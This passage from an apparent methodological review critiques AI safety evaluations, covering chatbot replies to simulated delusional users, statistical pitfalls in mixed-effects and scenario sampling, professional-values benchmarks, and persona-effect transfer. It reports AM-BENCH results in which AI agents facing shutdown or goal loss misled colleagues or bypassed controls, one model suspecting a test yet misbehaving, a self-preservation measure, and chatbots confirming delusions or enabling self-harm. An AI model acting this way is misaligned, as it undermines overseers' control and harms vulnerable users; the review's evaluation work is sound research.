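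The delusion and distress-only versions aren't perfectly matched, however. Delusion messages are 7 to 11 words longer on average and address the chatbot as "you" more often. In the harm phase, they contain about as many words linked to suicide and depression as the distress-only messages, or slightly more, so a lack of warning words cannot explain why a model fails to step in. But the instructions change how the user talks about harm. Spiritual personas, for instance, must present dangerous acts as steps in a divine plan, not as self-destruction. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from this framing rather than the delusion itself.

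The two conversations also diverge because the simulated user reacts to each reply. In the delusion version, the user must react to any validation with excitement or deeper conviction, so a model that validates the delusion early faces a more convinced user later. The design therefore measures how a delusion affects a whole conversation rather than how the model interprets a single message.

### Results by tested model

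A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored every reply on three measures. Delusion confirmation and harm enablement were each scored from 0 (safest) to 2. The third measure, safety intervention, was marked present if the reply directed the user to professional or social support.

Under delusional framing, fewer than 5% of turns by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for the three smaller models. These counts include replies that continued the conversation without endorsing or questioning the belief, but the average scores suggest that most of the counted replies received the maximum score of 2. In distress-only conversations, the figure was below 6% for every model, but this comparison is not very informative because a user without a delusion gives the model almost nothing to confirm.

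Interventions and harm enablement are fairer to compare, since both apply with or without a delusion. The table shows the results for the harm phase.

| Tested model | Turns with an intervention: distress only | Delusion | Change in points | Harm enablement: distress only | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | +1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
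| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | +8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | −9 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | −30 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29% | 6% | −24 | 0.67 | 1.29 |

(The changes come from unrounded rates.)

The headline finding holds for the last three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 intervened almost every time in both versions, and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often with delusional users. Across all six models, the intervention rate fell by an average of 9 points, but only Llama-3.1-8B changed by about that much. The reduction of "up to 4.5 times" in the abstract is for OLMo on the evenly paced trajectory, where its rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%. Over all three trajectories, its rate fell by a factor of about 3.5.

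The claim that models recognise the distress comes from a separate test, in which the four open-weight models had to rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns they chose "moderate", the highest available rating, for 94 to 100% of distress-only messages and 88 to 99% of delusional ones. This shows that they can identify distress when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted.

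### Themes, trajectories and personas

The next table shows results for the delusion version by theme for the four open-weight models. Confirmation is the average score over all turns, and interventions are the percentage of harm-phase turns in which the model intervened.

| Tested model | Confirmation: emotional | Sentient AI | Spiritual | Interventions: emotional | Sentient AI | Spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
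| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 89 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 71 | 32 | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.07 | 0.77 | 1.45 | 22 | 8 | 5 |

Which type of delusion produces the worst failures depends on the measure. All four models confirm spiritual delusions the most, but three of them intervene least often with users who believe the chatbot is sentient. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that spiritual delusions produce the worst failures, which fits the confirmation results.

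The theme comparison also lacks the matching that makes the main comparison convincing. Each persona has only one theme, so the columns compare different groups of nine to eleven personas. If the spiritual personas were also harder to help in their distress-only conversations, part of the difference would come from the personas. The paper doesn't give distress-only results by theme, which would help settle this.

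The trajectories made little difference to average scores, but all three end with the same four turns in the harm phase, which weakens this result as evidence of robustness. The analysis also tests only whether the trajectory raises or lowers scores overall, not whether it changes the effect of a delusion.

The paper doesn't break down results by persona, but its averages give a lower bound on how many personas the drop affects. OLMo intervened at least once during the harm phase in 66% of distress-only conversations and 22% of delusional ones. Each model has 90 matched pairs (30 personas × 3 trajectories), so at least about 40 pairs had an intervention in the distress-only version and none in the delusion version. Each persona has three pairs, so the drop affects at least 13 personas. The averages aren't enough to tell whether it affects the other 17.

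### The mixed-effects model, term by term

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that combines effects common to all the data with adjustments for groups within it, such as all the conversations with one persona. Aquilina and colleagues' model for interventions is

log odds of an intervention = phase + context + phase × context + trajectory + tested model + persona + conversation.

The odds are the probability of an intervention divided by the probability of no intervention, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5.

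| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Phase | The change in interventions as distress grows, without a delusion |
| Context | The effect of adding a delusion during mild distress |
| Phase × context | How much that effect changes in later phases |
| Trajectory, tested model | A constant increase or decrease for each trajectory and each tested model |
| Persona | A random intercept, which lets each persona have a higher or lower average |
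| Conversation | Another random intercept, because turns in one conversation tend to have similar scores |

During mild distress, a delusion multiplies the odds of an intervention by 1.62. In the harm phase, the interaction reduces this multiplier to 0.63 (1.62 × 0.39), so a delusion would lower an intervention rate of 60% to about 49%.

The formula has only one context effect for all six tested models, but the results table shows that context moved them in different directions. A pooled estimate averages such opposing effects towards zero. To avoid this problem, *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, lets the effect of one of its variables differ between models. Adding a tested model × context term here would let the context effect differ in the same way.

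The formula also assumes that a delusion has the same effect on every persona. Two invented personas, Ruth and Omar, show what this means. The table gives intervention rates in percent. (The real model works with log odds, but percentages are easier to follow.)

| Persona | Actual rate: distress only | Delusion | Random intercept only: distress only | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
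| Omar | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

On average, the delusion lowers the rate by 20 points, but Ruth's rate falls by 40 points and Omar's doesn't change. A random intercept puts Ruth 10 points above the overall average and Omar 10 below, but still gives both the same 20-point drop. A *random slope* lets the effect differ between personas, so the model can fit both.

Leaving out the slope also makes the estimated uncertainty too small. The model treats Ruth's strong reaction as independent chance variation in each of her delusional conversations, so running more conversations with her makes the average effect look more certain than it is. Suppose the effect varies between personas with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 personas, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points, however many conversations each persona has.

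According to Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, a model that tests an interaction should include, for each type of unit with repeated observations, a random slope for the largest combination of the interacting factors that vary within the unit. Each persona appears in every phase and both contexts, so the model needs a random phase × context slope for personas. Each conversation covers several phases but only one context, so the model also needs a random phase slope for conversations. Aquilina and colleagues' model includes neither, so its p-values are probably too small.

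Adding every slope is not always possible. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* warns that needless slopes make real effects harder to detect and that a model with too many may fail to converge, meaning the software finds no stable estimates. Convergence could easily fail here too, since some of Aquilina and colleagues' models of delusion confirmation already failed to converge when they added variables for the user's vocabulary.

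Whether a safety prompt helps also depends on whether the simulated user has a delusion. Asking a model to rate distress before replying multiplied the odds of a worse harm-enablement score by 0.36 in distress-only conversations, but by 0.97 in conversations with a delusion (0.36 times an interaction term of 2.69), which is almost no benefit. Asking the model to identify any delusion and then recommend a response worked better, lowering average confirmation from 0.88 to 0.60 with delusional users. In the harm phase, this prompt raised interventions from 36% to 45% with a delusion and from 47% to 58% without one. The gap did not shrink, so the abstract's claim that the prompt closes the safety gap is too strong.

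### Matched contrasts and a second judge

For the first table of results, Aquilina and colleagues used a simpler check. For each tested model, they subtracted the distress-only rate from the delusion rate within each matched pair, then averaged the 90 differences. This method doesn't assume that a delusion affects all models or personas equally, and it reveals the increase for Llama-3.3-70B that the pooled estimate hides. The paper reports only the averages. Confidence intervals that account for each persona contributing three pairs, or a count of the personas whose rates fell, would show how far the result holds across personas.

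They also repeated the analysis with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The paper reports that every directional conclusion held or grew stronger, but the key interaction for interventions became much weaker, moving from 0.39 to 0.72. The 0.72 alone does not establish that interventions fell. If the effect during mild distress were still 1.62, the combined effect in the harm phase would be 1.62 × 0.72 = 1.17, a slight increase. The paper doesn't report the second judge's estimate for mild distress, so it is unclear whether the pooled drop holds with that judge. The large drops for OLMo and Qwen may well hold, but the matched contrasts by model come only from the first judge.

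### Interactions between users and chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether differences between chatbots depend on the user. Its 30 simulated users combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations, and a judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the simulated users were told to provoke failures, the ratings do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

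Ratings were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the chatbots also gave concerning replies to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder who wanted to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky, which a breakdown by vulnerability alone would hide. Differences between chatbots also varied significantly with both vulnerability and intent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe with nearly all users and both Grok models were concerning with many, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied more with the user.

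These tests measure the differences against the variation across three runs of the same conversation setup. They therefore show that the pattern would probably recur with the same 30 simulated users, but not that it would hold for new ones.

Claude models played both the user and the judge in the main experiment, which might have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weilnhammer and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its rating rose from 1.02 to 1.9 (lower is better). They consider the concern ruled out because 1.9 is still below the 3.02 scored by the next-best chatbot, GPT-5. However, GPT-5's score came from the original set-up, and they reran no other chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show which would rank first with the new user and judge.

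### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, instead of using simulated users. At each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. The researchers score this reply but don't add it to the conversation, so every model responds to identical messages.

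Moore and colleagues found that all the tested models showed some behaviour linked to delusions, and that newer or larger models were not always better. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The near-perfect results of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in 16-turn simulations may therefore not hold in much longer conversations. These failure rates do not represent everyday use, though, because Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved harmfully.

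*SimAI* (2026), a test with 42 simulated vulnerable users, compared GPT-5.4 with and without extra reasoning. It calculated uncertainty by resampling whole participants and then conversations, which, like a random slope, allows the effect to vary between participants. Extra reasoning lowered the rate of delusion-linked replies by 2.6 points, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −5.5 to +0.4, so the data don't establish a benefit. The paper recommends checking such results against experts playing the same roles and, where ethical, against real conversations.

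### Prompts that share a batch

The wording of a persona can also affect the result. *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash play ordinary people with symptoms and choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. One prompt described the person in a short paragraph, and the other listed the same kind of information. The two prompts led to different actions in 2 of 24 mild cases (8.3%) and 10 of 24 red-flag cases (41.7%), in which the symptoms could signal an emergency. Harada suggests that several actions are defensible in red-flag cases, so a small change in wording can change the choice.

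In a pilot, Harada ran both prompts in the same batch, and they produced the same action in all 40 cases. He warns that this agreement is misleading, because the first answer was available to the model while it wrote the second, so it could repeat it. When he ran the prompts separately on 24 cases of medium severity, the actions differed in 0%, 8.3% and 45.8% of cases across three runs.

This variation also weakens the comparison between mild and red-flag cases. The 33-point difference between them comes from a single run of each set, while runs of the medium-severity set differed by as much as 46 points. Harada's agreement figures for the medium-severity cases imply that two runs of the same prompt produced different actions, on average, at least 56% of the time for the paragraph prompt and at least 35% for the list prompt. If red-flag cases vary as much, chance alone could produce a 41.7%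 mismatch. The run with no mismatches is also suspicious, because with that much variation two independent runs would almost never agree on all 24 cases. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator would need to run each prompt several times in separate calls and check whether answers differ more often between prompts than between repeats of the same prompt.

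## Value and misconduct findings across scenario families

Running one prompt many times shows how much a model's answer to that prompt varies, but not whether the model would behave the same way in a different story. Most claims about a model's values or misconduct imply that it would. These claims depend on results across scenario families, so how evaluators build and weight the families can matter as much as how many conversations they run.

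### Many versions of one story

Evaluators often start from a *template*, a situation with some details left open, and fill it in several ways. In one template from *ContextAdapt*, which tests how models apply values in different professions, someone asks a professional a direct question whose honest answer is unwelcome. A patient asks a doctor about returning to a physically demanding job, a client asks a solicitor about the chances at trial, and a saver asks a financial adviser about retiring at 60. Because the dilemma stays the same, if a model answers the patient frankly but not the client, the difference is more likely due to the profession than to the dilemma.

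The shared plot has a cost. Like repeated runs of one scenario, versions of one template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template has m versions, and results for two versions of the same template correlate at ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose evaluators write ten versions of each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 200 scenarios are worth about 36 independent ones. Another 200 versions of the same templates would raise this to only 38, while 20 new templates with ten versions each would raise it to 73.

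*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short stories, each run 30 times per model at temperature 0. The repeated runs are almost identical, so ρ is close to 1 and the design effect is close to 30. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5 (√30), so the benchmark averages the runs of each story first. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine distinct sentences. Resampling those rows would not be useful, because it would only estimate how the score changes with further rearrangements of the nine sentences.

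Repetition is especially misleading when evaluators want to show that a harm is rare. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving none across 299 approximately independent prompts. If the prompts were instead ten versions each of about 30 templates, with ρ again at 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 54 independent prompts, and the same model would give no harmful answers roughly half the time.

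### Families of unequal size

A pooled average gives larger scenario families more weight, so it can hide a large difference between models. The table below shows two models' misconduct rates in an invented example with 90 office scenarios and 10 hospital scenarios.

| Model | Office (90 scenarios) | Hospital (10 scenarios) | Pooled | Equal family weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 60% | 15% | 35% |
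| E | 15% | 20% | 15.5% | 17.5% |

Model D misbehaves in 9 of 90 office scenarios (10%) and 6 of 10 hospital scenarios (60%), or 15% of all scenarios. Models D and E look equally safe in the pooled results, but if both families count equally, D's rate rises to 35% and it looks twice as bad as E.

Neither average is right in general, because the weights depend on how many scenarios and families were included. Pooling gives hospitals a tenth of the weight because there are only ten hospital scenarios, while equal weighting gives them half because there are two families. Equal weighting is also less precise here, since ten scenarios determine half of the result. For model D, the standard error is about 7.9 points with equal weights and 3.2 points with pooling. An operator who knows how often each situation occurs can weight the families accordingly, but only if the evaluators publish the result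 for each family.

### Professional values in four domains

*ContextAdapt* uses 24 professional codes and standards to determine what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. It has 107 scenarios, written from ten templates. Of these, 80 test the ordinary rule and 24 test documented exceptions, such as when a solicitor may act without a client's instructions. The other three concern contested rules and have no score.

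Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. Three LLM judges scored whether the recommended action matched the professional rule (1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial or hedged match, 0 otherwise). They also classified the justification, for example as an appeal to the correct professional framework or to a general principle. The panel's score is the median for actions and the majority verdict for justifications. The average action score was 95.9%, but correct professional justifications were much less common. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave one in 76.9% of its answers, the highest share of any model, and Gemma 2 27B had the lowest share, at 25.6%.

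In a second experiment with 18 scenario families, the researchers varied three details that should not change the right answer. They made the stakes high or low, had the model decide or only advise, and either named the profession or left the model to infer it. Only the stakes made much difference. Scores were 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low.

The researchers then recalculated their findings in several ways, and the table shows the range of results for each. A dash means they report no result. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

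| Finding | Full data | Without one domain | Without one template or family | Equal weights | One judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions | 95.9% | 95.3 to 96.4 | 95.2 to 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.1 to 96.8 |
| Correct professional justification | 46.1% | 36.0 to 53.7 | 43.5 to 49.6 | 46.9 | 28.9 to 50.6 |
| High minus low stakes, in points | 10.3 | 7.6 to 12.2 | 7.1 to 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.2 to 11.3 |
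| Deciding minus advising | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.2 | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Profession named minus implied | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 | – | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Exceptions minus ordinary rules | −2.5 | – | −5.7 to +1.2 | – | – |
| Model ranking by justification, Spearman with full data | 1 | .95 to 1.00 | .98 to 1.00 | – | – |
| Model ranking by action, Spearman with full data | 1 | – | .78 to 1.00 | – | – |

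Equal weighting hardly changes the first two rows because the 12 combinations of value and domain each contain 5 to 12 scenarios and all have action scores between 90.6% and 99.4%. The small rise to 96.2% occurs because honesty has the highest scores but the fewest scenarios. National security differs most from the other domains, since many of its duties protect an institution rather than a person. Leaving it out and weighting the rest equally gives 96.6% for actions, 53.9% for justifications and a stakes gap of 8.0 points.

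The 46.1% rate of correct justifications is much less stable than the model ranking based on it. Removing the law scenarios lowers the rate to 36.0%, and removing the national security scenarios raises it to 53.7%. These changes and the number of scenarios per domain imply that models gave a correct professional justification in about 79% of answers in law, 51% in finance, 32% in medicine and 27% in national security. A benchmark with more legal scenarios would therefore have produced a considerably higher rate from the same models. The rate also depends on the judge. Command A accepted 28.9% of the justifications, while the other two judges accepted about half. The judges' rankings of the models still correlated at .89 to .98, and all three put the same model first and the same model last.

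The stakes gap is positive throughout the table, but its size depends on the mix of scenarios. In medical honesty scenarios, the doctor should tell the patient the truth at both high and low stakes. Llama 3.1 70B did so every time at high stakes but scored only 8.8% at low stakes. In medical confidentiality scenarios, the doctor should keep the secret in both cases, and 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. In both kinds of scenario, the models disclosed more when the harm seemed more serious, which is right in the honesty scenarios but wrong in the confidentiality ones. A benchmark with more medical confidentiality scenarios would therefore have found an overall gap smaller than 10.3 points. Leaving out one family at a time is too mild a test to reveal this.

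A panel's median score can also hide disagreement among its judges. For scenarios about keeping an institution's secrets, the median was 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes. Two judges found a large gap, but GPT-5.6 Luna found almost none, giving 75.0% at high stakes and 75.6% at low stakes. The median follows the two judges that agree. The researchers treat the result as an illustration, not a finding, which seems right.

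All three judges are also among the 12 tested models. Command A scored its own answers 4.7 points higher on actions than expected from its usual differences with the other judges. The best and worst models are 7.1 points apart on that measure, so a preference of this size could affect a ranking made by Command A alone. The panel's ranking uses a median, which limits the effect.

### When a ranking survives and a finer claim does not

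All the models answer the same scenarios, so removing a difficult template raises nearly every score and leaves the ranking largely unchanged. The comparison between exceptions and ordinary rules is more sensitive to such removals because it uses two different groups of scenarios, and removing a difficult exception raises the score for only one of them.

Large differences are also more stable than small ones. The models' scores for using correct justifications span 51 points, so a change of a few points rarely alters their order. Exceptions and ordinary rules differ by only 2.5 points, and removing a single template reversed the sign of that difference. The ranking by action is less stable than the ranking by justification because six of the 12 models score between 97.0% and 97.9%.

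*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, found a similar pattern. After the study accounted for correlation between answers on the same topic, the large effects of political framing remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

The lower score for exceptions may also reflect how borderline cases are scored, which leaving out templates cannot fix. Each exception has three scenarios, one where its conditions are clearly met, one where they are clearly unmet and one that is borderline. The borderline cases scored 86.7%. If they make up 8 of the 24 exception scenarios, the other 16 averaged about 97.6%, slightly higher than the 96.5% for ordinary rules, and the whole shortfall would then come from the borderline cases. The judges are told that an answer to a borderline case will normally count as a partial match, which is worth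 half a point. A model that correctly identifies such a case as uncertain may therefore lose marks for it.

### One misconduct rate for 35 stories

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied misconduct that no user had requested. Each scenario gives an AI agent routine office tasks and simulated tools, such as email and company records. While working, the agent learns that it may be shut down or lose its current goal, or a tool or data it relies on. It also comes across an improper way to respond, such as misleading a colleague or bypassing a control.

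The benchmark has 35 scenarios, one for each pairing of five kinds of threat with seven industries. Ten models went through every scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model. GPT-5 mini judged whether the agent had misbehaved, and unclear cases counted as good behaviour. On 105 responses, its verdicts agreed well with a human expert's (kappa = 0.79). The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows misconduct rates in percent.

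| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
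| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's misconduct rate averaged 62.1% over all 35 scenarios, but 84.6% over the seven industries for the kind of threat it reacted to most. An overall rate of 62% could mean that the model misbehaves about 62% of the time in every scenario, or that it always misbehaves in 22 scenarios and never in the other 13. An operator would respond differently in the second case, because there would be many situations where the model is safe.

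Results vary widely by scenario. In the office scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved often when it faced a shutdown, and Gemini 3.1 Pro when it faced a downgrade of its reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues report that no two models have the same pattern of weaknesses. With 25 runs per scenario, chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. But each kind of threat has only one story per industry, so the patterns may be specific to those stories. Testing several different stories for the same threat and industry could show whether they are, which more runs of the same stories would not.

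The averages are also less certain than they would be with 875 independent runs, because the runs come from only 35 scenarios. If every run were independent, the standard error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate would be 1.6 points. If its rates in individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40/√35, or 6.8 points. The 62-point gap between the highest and lowest models is large enough to hold under either calculation.

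The claim that larger models within a family are safer has much weaker support. It rests on rates of 12.5%, 14.3% and 18.5% for the three sizes of GPT-5.4. If the difference between the largest and smallest models varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference is 4.2 points, and the observed difference of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

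Comparisons between kinds of threat have another weakness, because the opportunities for misconduct also differ. All three scenarios in which the agent can manipulate its own evaluation involve a threat to its reasoning ability. If agents misbehaved more in these scenarios, the cause could be the threat, the opportunity or the details of the story. Covering every combination of threat, opportunity and industry would take 245 scenarios, and the researchers left most of them out because many would not be credible.

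Removing the threat or the opportunity gives firmer evidence because the rest of each story stays the same. Misconduct almost disappeared in every model when both were absent, so these agents rarely misbehaved spontaneously in routine work. Seven of the ten models misbehaved most when both were present. GPT-5.4 mini and nano misbehaved slightly more with the opportunity alone than with both, so the threat did not increase misconduct in every model.

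A single misconduct rate therefore summarizes how a model behaves in a chosen set of scenarios. Kaur points out that any harm rate depends on the model and also on how evaluators try to provoke harm, what they count as harm and which cases they sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6's misconduct rate of 0.2%, or about two runs out of 875, is good evidence that it resists the temptations in these 35 scenarios, but weaker evidence that it would resist others. Even a perfect record in 35 independent scenarios would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with misconduct in about 8% of similar ones.

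### Scenarios written with automated tools

Evaluators can cover many more scenarios if language models help write them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories. Some scenarios came from Bloom, which turns a description of a behaviour into ideas for test situations. Others came from Petri, which looks for a model's weaknesses through adversarial conversations. The researchers wrote the rest by hand from real incidents and earlier safety testing, and people reviewed all the machine-made scenarios before including them.

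Many of the conversations adapt to the tested model. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses money on every customer. If the model points this out, the user argues back, and if it still objects, the user claims to have experience as a founder. A model that gives in at once never faces the later arguments. Adapting this way avoids unnecessary turns, but two models scored on the same scenario may have faced different amounts of pressure.

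Robustness to attacks has the fewest scenarios (75) and avoiding manipulation has the most (239), so a pooled pass rate gives robustness the least weight and manipulation more than three times as much. Robustness is also the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall with 4.66 out of 5, scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness.

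Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. When Petrova and Burden analysed scores on 37 behaviours, a single general factor explained 60.2% of the variance. This is consistent with the uneven patterns in AM-Bench, because a model can be better than its rivals overall and still have its own weaknesses.

Self-preservation, which AM-Bench tests with shutdown threats, was the only behaviour that did not follow the general pattern; its correlation with the general factor was −0.11. Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their rubric gives high scores to models that accept human control, so a negative correlation would suggest that better-behaved models are more inclined to preserve themselves. With only 24 models, −0.11 is indistinguishable from zero, so neither interpretation has much support.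 A good overall score is therefore little help in predicting how a model will respond to a shutdown threat.

Having many scenarios helps little if they are unrealistic, so Petrova and Burden had people with AI expertise rate the realism of 100 of them from 1 to 5, with five raters for each scenario.

| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Is the user's intent clear? | 4.35 |
| Is it important for an AI to handle this well? | 4.23 |
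| Does the scenario test the behaviour it claims to test? | 4.17 |
| Does the exchange feel natural? | 3.91 |
| Is it likely to occur in real use? | 3.86 |

The paper reports the average across all five questions, 4.10, as "overall realism", but a scenario can be clear, important and well aimed without being realistic. The two questions most directly about realism have the lowest ratings, averaging 3.89. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility to deliberate attacks on the model, which ordinary users seldom attempt. That explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require ratings for each category and each method of writing. Those ratings would also show whether the machine-made scenarios were less realistic than the others.

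People's ratings also can't show whether the tested model finds a scenario realistic. To avoid making their agents suspicious, Zhang and colleagues revealed threats and opportunities only indirectly, through messages and records. But in one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that its planned replacement might be a test and still misbehaved. A model that suspects a test could behave better than it would in a real office, or it could treat the situation as a game and behave worse. Comparing misconduct rates between runs where the model mentions a possible test and runs where it doesn't would give a first indication of whether suspicion affects behavior, although a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

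## Whether a measured persona effect predicts answers in new settings

Most of the checks so far compare results from two settings for similarity. A harder check uses the result from one setting to predict answers in another and measures the error. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) does this with models of how people value lotteries, estimating them on data from one domain, such as one class of lotteries, and testing their predictions in another. Machine-learning models predicted better than standard economic models within a domain but worse across domains. A test within one domain would therefore have favoured the wrong model for predictions in a new domain.

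*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that tested user simulators) applies the same idea to personas assigned to the tested model. Researchers who simulate survey respondents might measure how risk tolerance changes a model's answers, then have to switch models or rewrite the prompt. They need to know whether the old measurement still helps or they must measure again.

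### From two answers to a persona effect

Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes, including age, country, risk tolerance, religious belief and exercise habits, using 287 short statements about a person. Each prompt gives four examples, then one statement, a situation and two options, A and B. The questions cover opinions, decisions, and judgments of other people's behaviour. They used 181 questions to fit their predictions and 45 new ones to test them.

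The models are seven pairs of open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a Base checkpoint and a later one that has also been trained to follow instructions.

A persona effect is the change in the log odds of answer A when one attribute changes:

z = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

persona effect = z with one value of the attribute − z with another value.

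Suppose option A is a share of a company's profits and option B is a fixed salary. A base model chooses A with a probability of 80% when the persona accepts high risk and 40% when the persona avoids it. The persona effect is the difference in log odds, ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 1.79. After training, the probabilities are 90% and 20%, and the effect is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 3.58. The *gain* is the factor by which training multiplies the effect, which is 2 in this example.

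### Shared scaling, reuse and refitting

Every method predicts the effect after training by multiplying the Base model's effect on a question, x, by a gain. The methods differ in where the gain comes from. In the table, the target is the model pair or prompt whose effects the researchers want to predict, and the source is the one from which they learned an earlier pattern of gains.

| Method | Prediction | What the target data determine |
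|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | g × x | One gain for every attribute and domain |
| Refitting | g(attribute, domain) × x | 171 separate gains (57 attributes × 3 domains) |
| Reuse | β × source gain × x | One amplitude, β, that makes all the source gains larger or smaller |
| Flexible reuse | (u + v × source gain) × x | Two numbers, for the average gain and for the differences between attributes |

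The baseline is shared scaling, which multiplies every persona effect by the same number. If training made a model twice as responsive to every persona, that one number would capture the whole change. The other methods can improve on this baseline only if training changes some persona effects more than others and those differences recur on new questions.

The score for each method is

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared actual effects),

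with weights that give the domains and categories of attribute equal influence. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no persona effect at all scores 0. Zhou and colleagues report differences in points, where one point is 0.01 of Q².

An invented example with four attributes shows how the methods can differ. Every Base effect is 1, so each effect after training equals the target's gain.

| Attribute | Effect to predict | Source gain | Shared scaling | Reuse | Refitting |
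|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| Religious belief | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| Occupation | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 2.3 |
| Exercise | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 1.7 |
| Q² | | | 0.978 | 0.956 | 1 |

The source and the target both double persona effects on average, but their gains differ for religious belief and occupation. Reuse applies the source's differences to the target and falls about 2 points below shared scaling. Flexible reuse would remove those differences by setting v to zero, and so match shared scaling. Refitting is perfect only because the example fits and tests the gains on the same numbers.

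### Patterns borrowed from another model

Refitting tests whether a model pair has a pattern worth transferring. In OLMo-3, the first stage of further training strengthened the persona effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and domain, but weakened the effect of gender in all three domains. Shared scaling can't represent this difference. The next table compares refitting, reuse and flexible reuse with shared scaling on the 45 new questions. For each pair, the last two columns average over the six patterns from the other pairs. An asterisk marks improvements from refitting that remain significant after allowing for uncertainty in the fitted gains and for testing seven pairs.

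| Target pair | Refitting, in points | Reuse, average | Flexible reuse, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3.1* | −1.8 | 0.2 |
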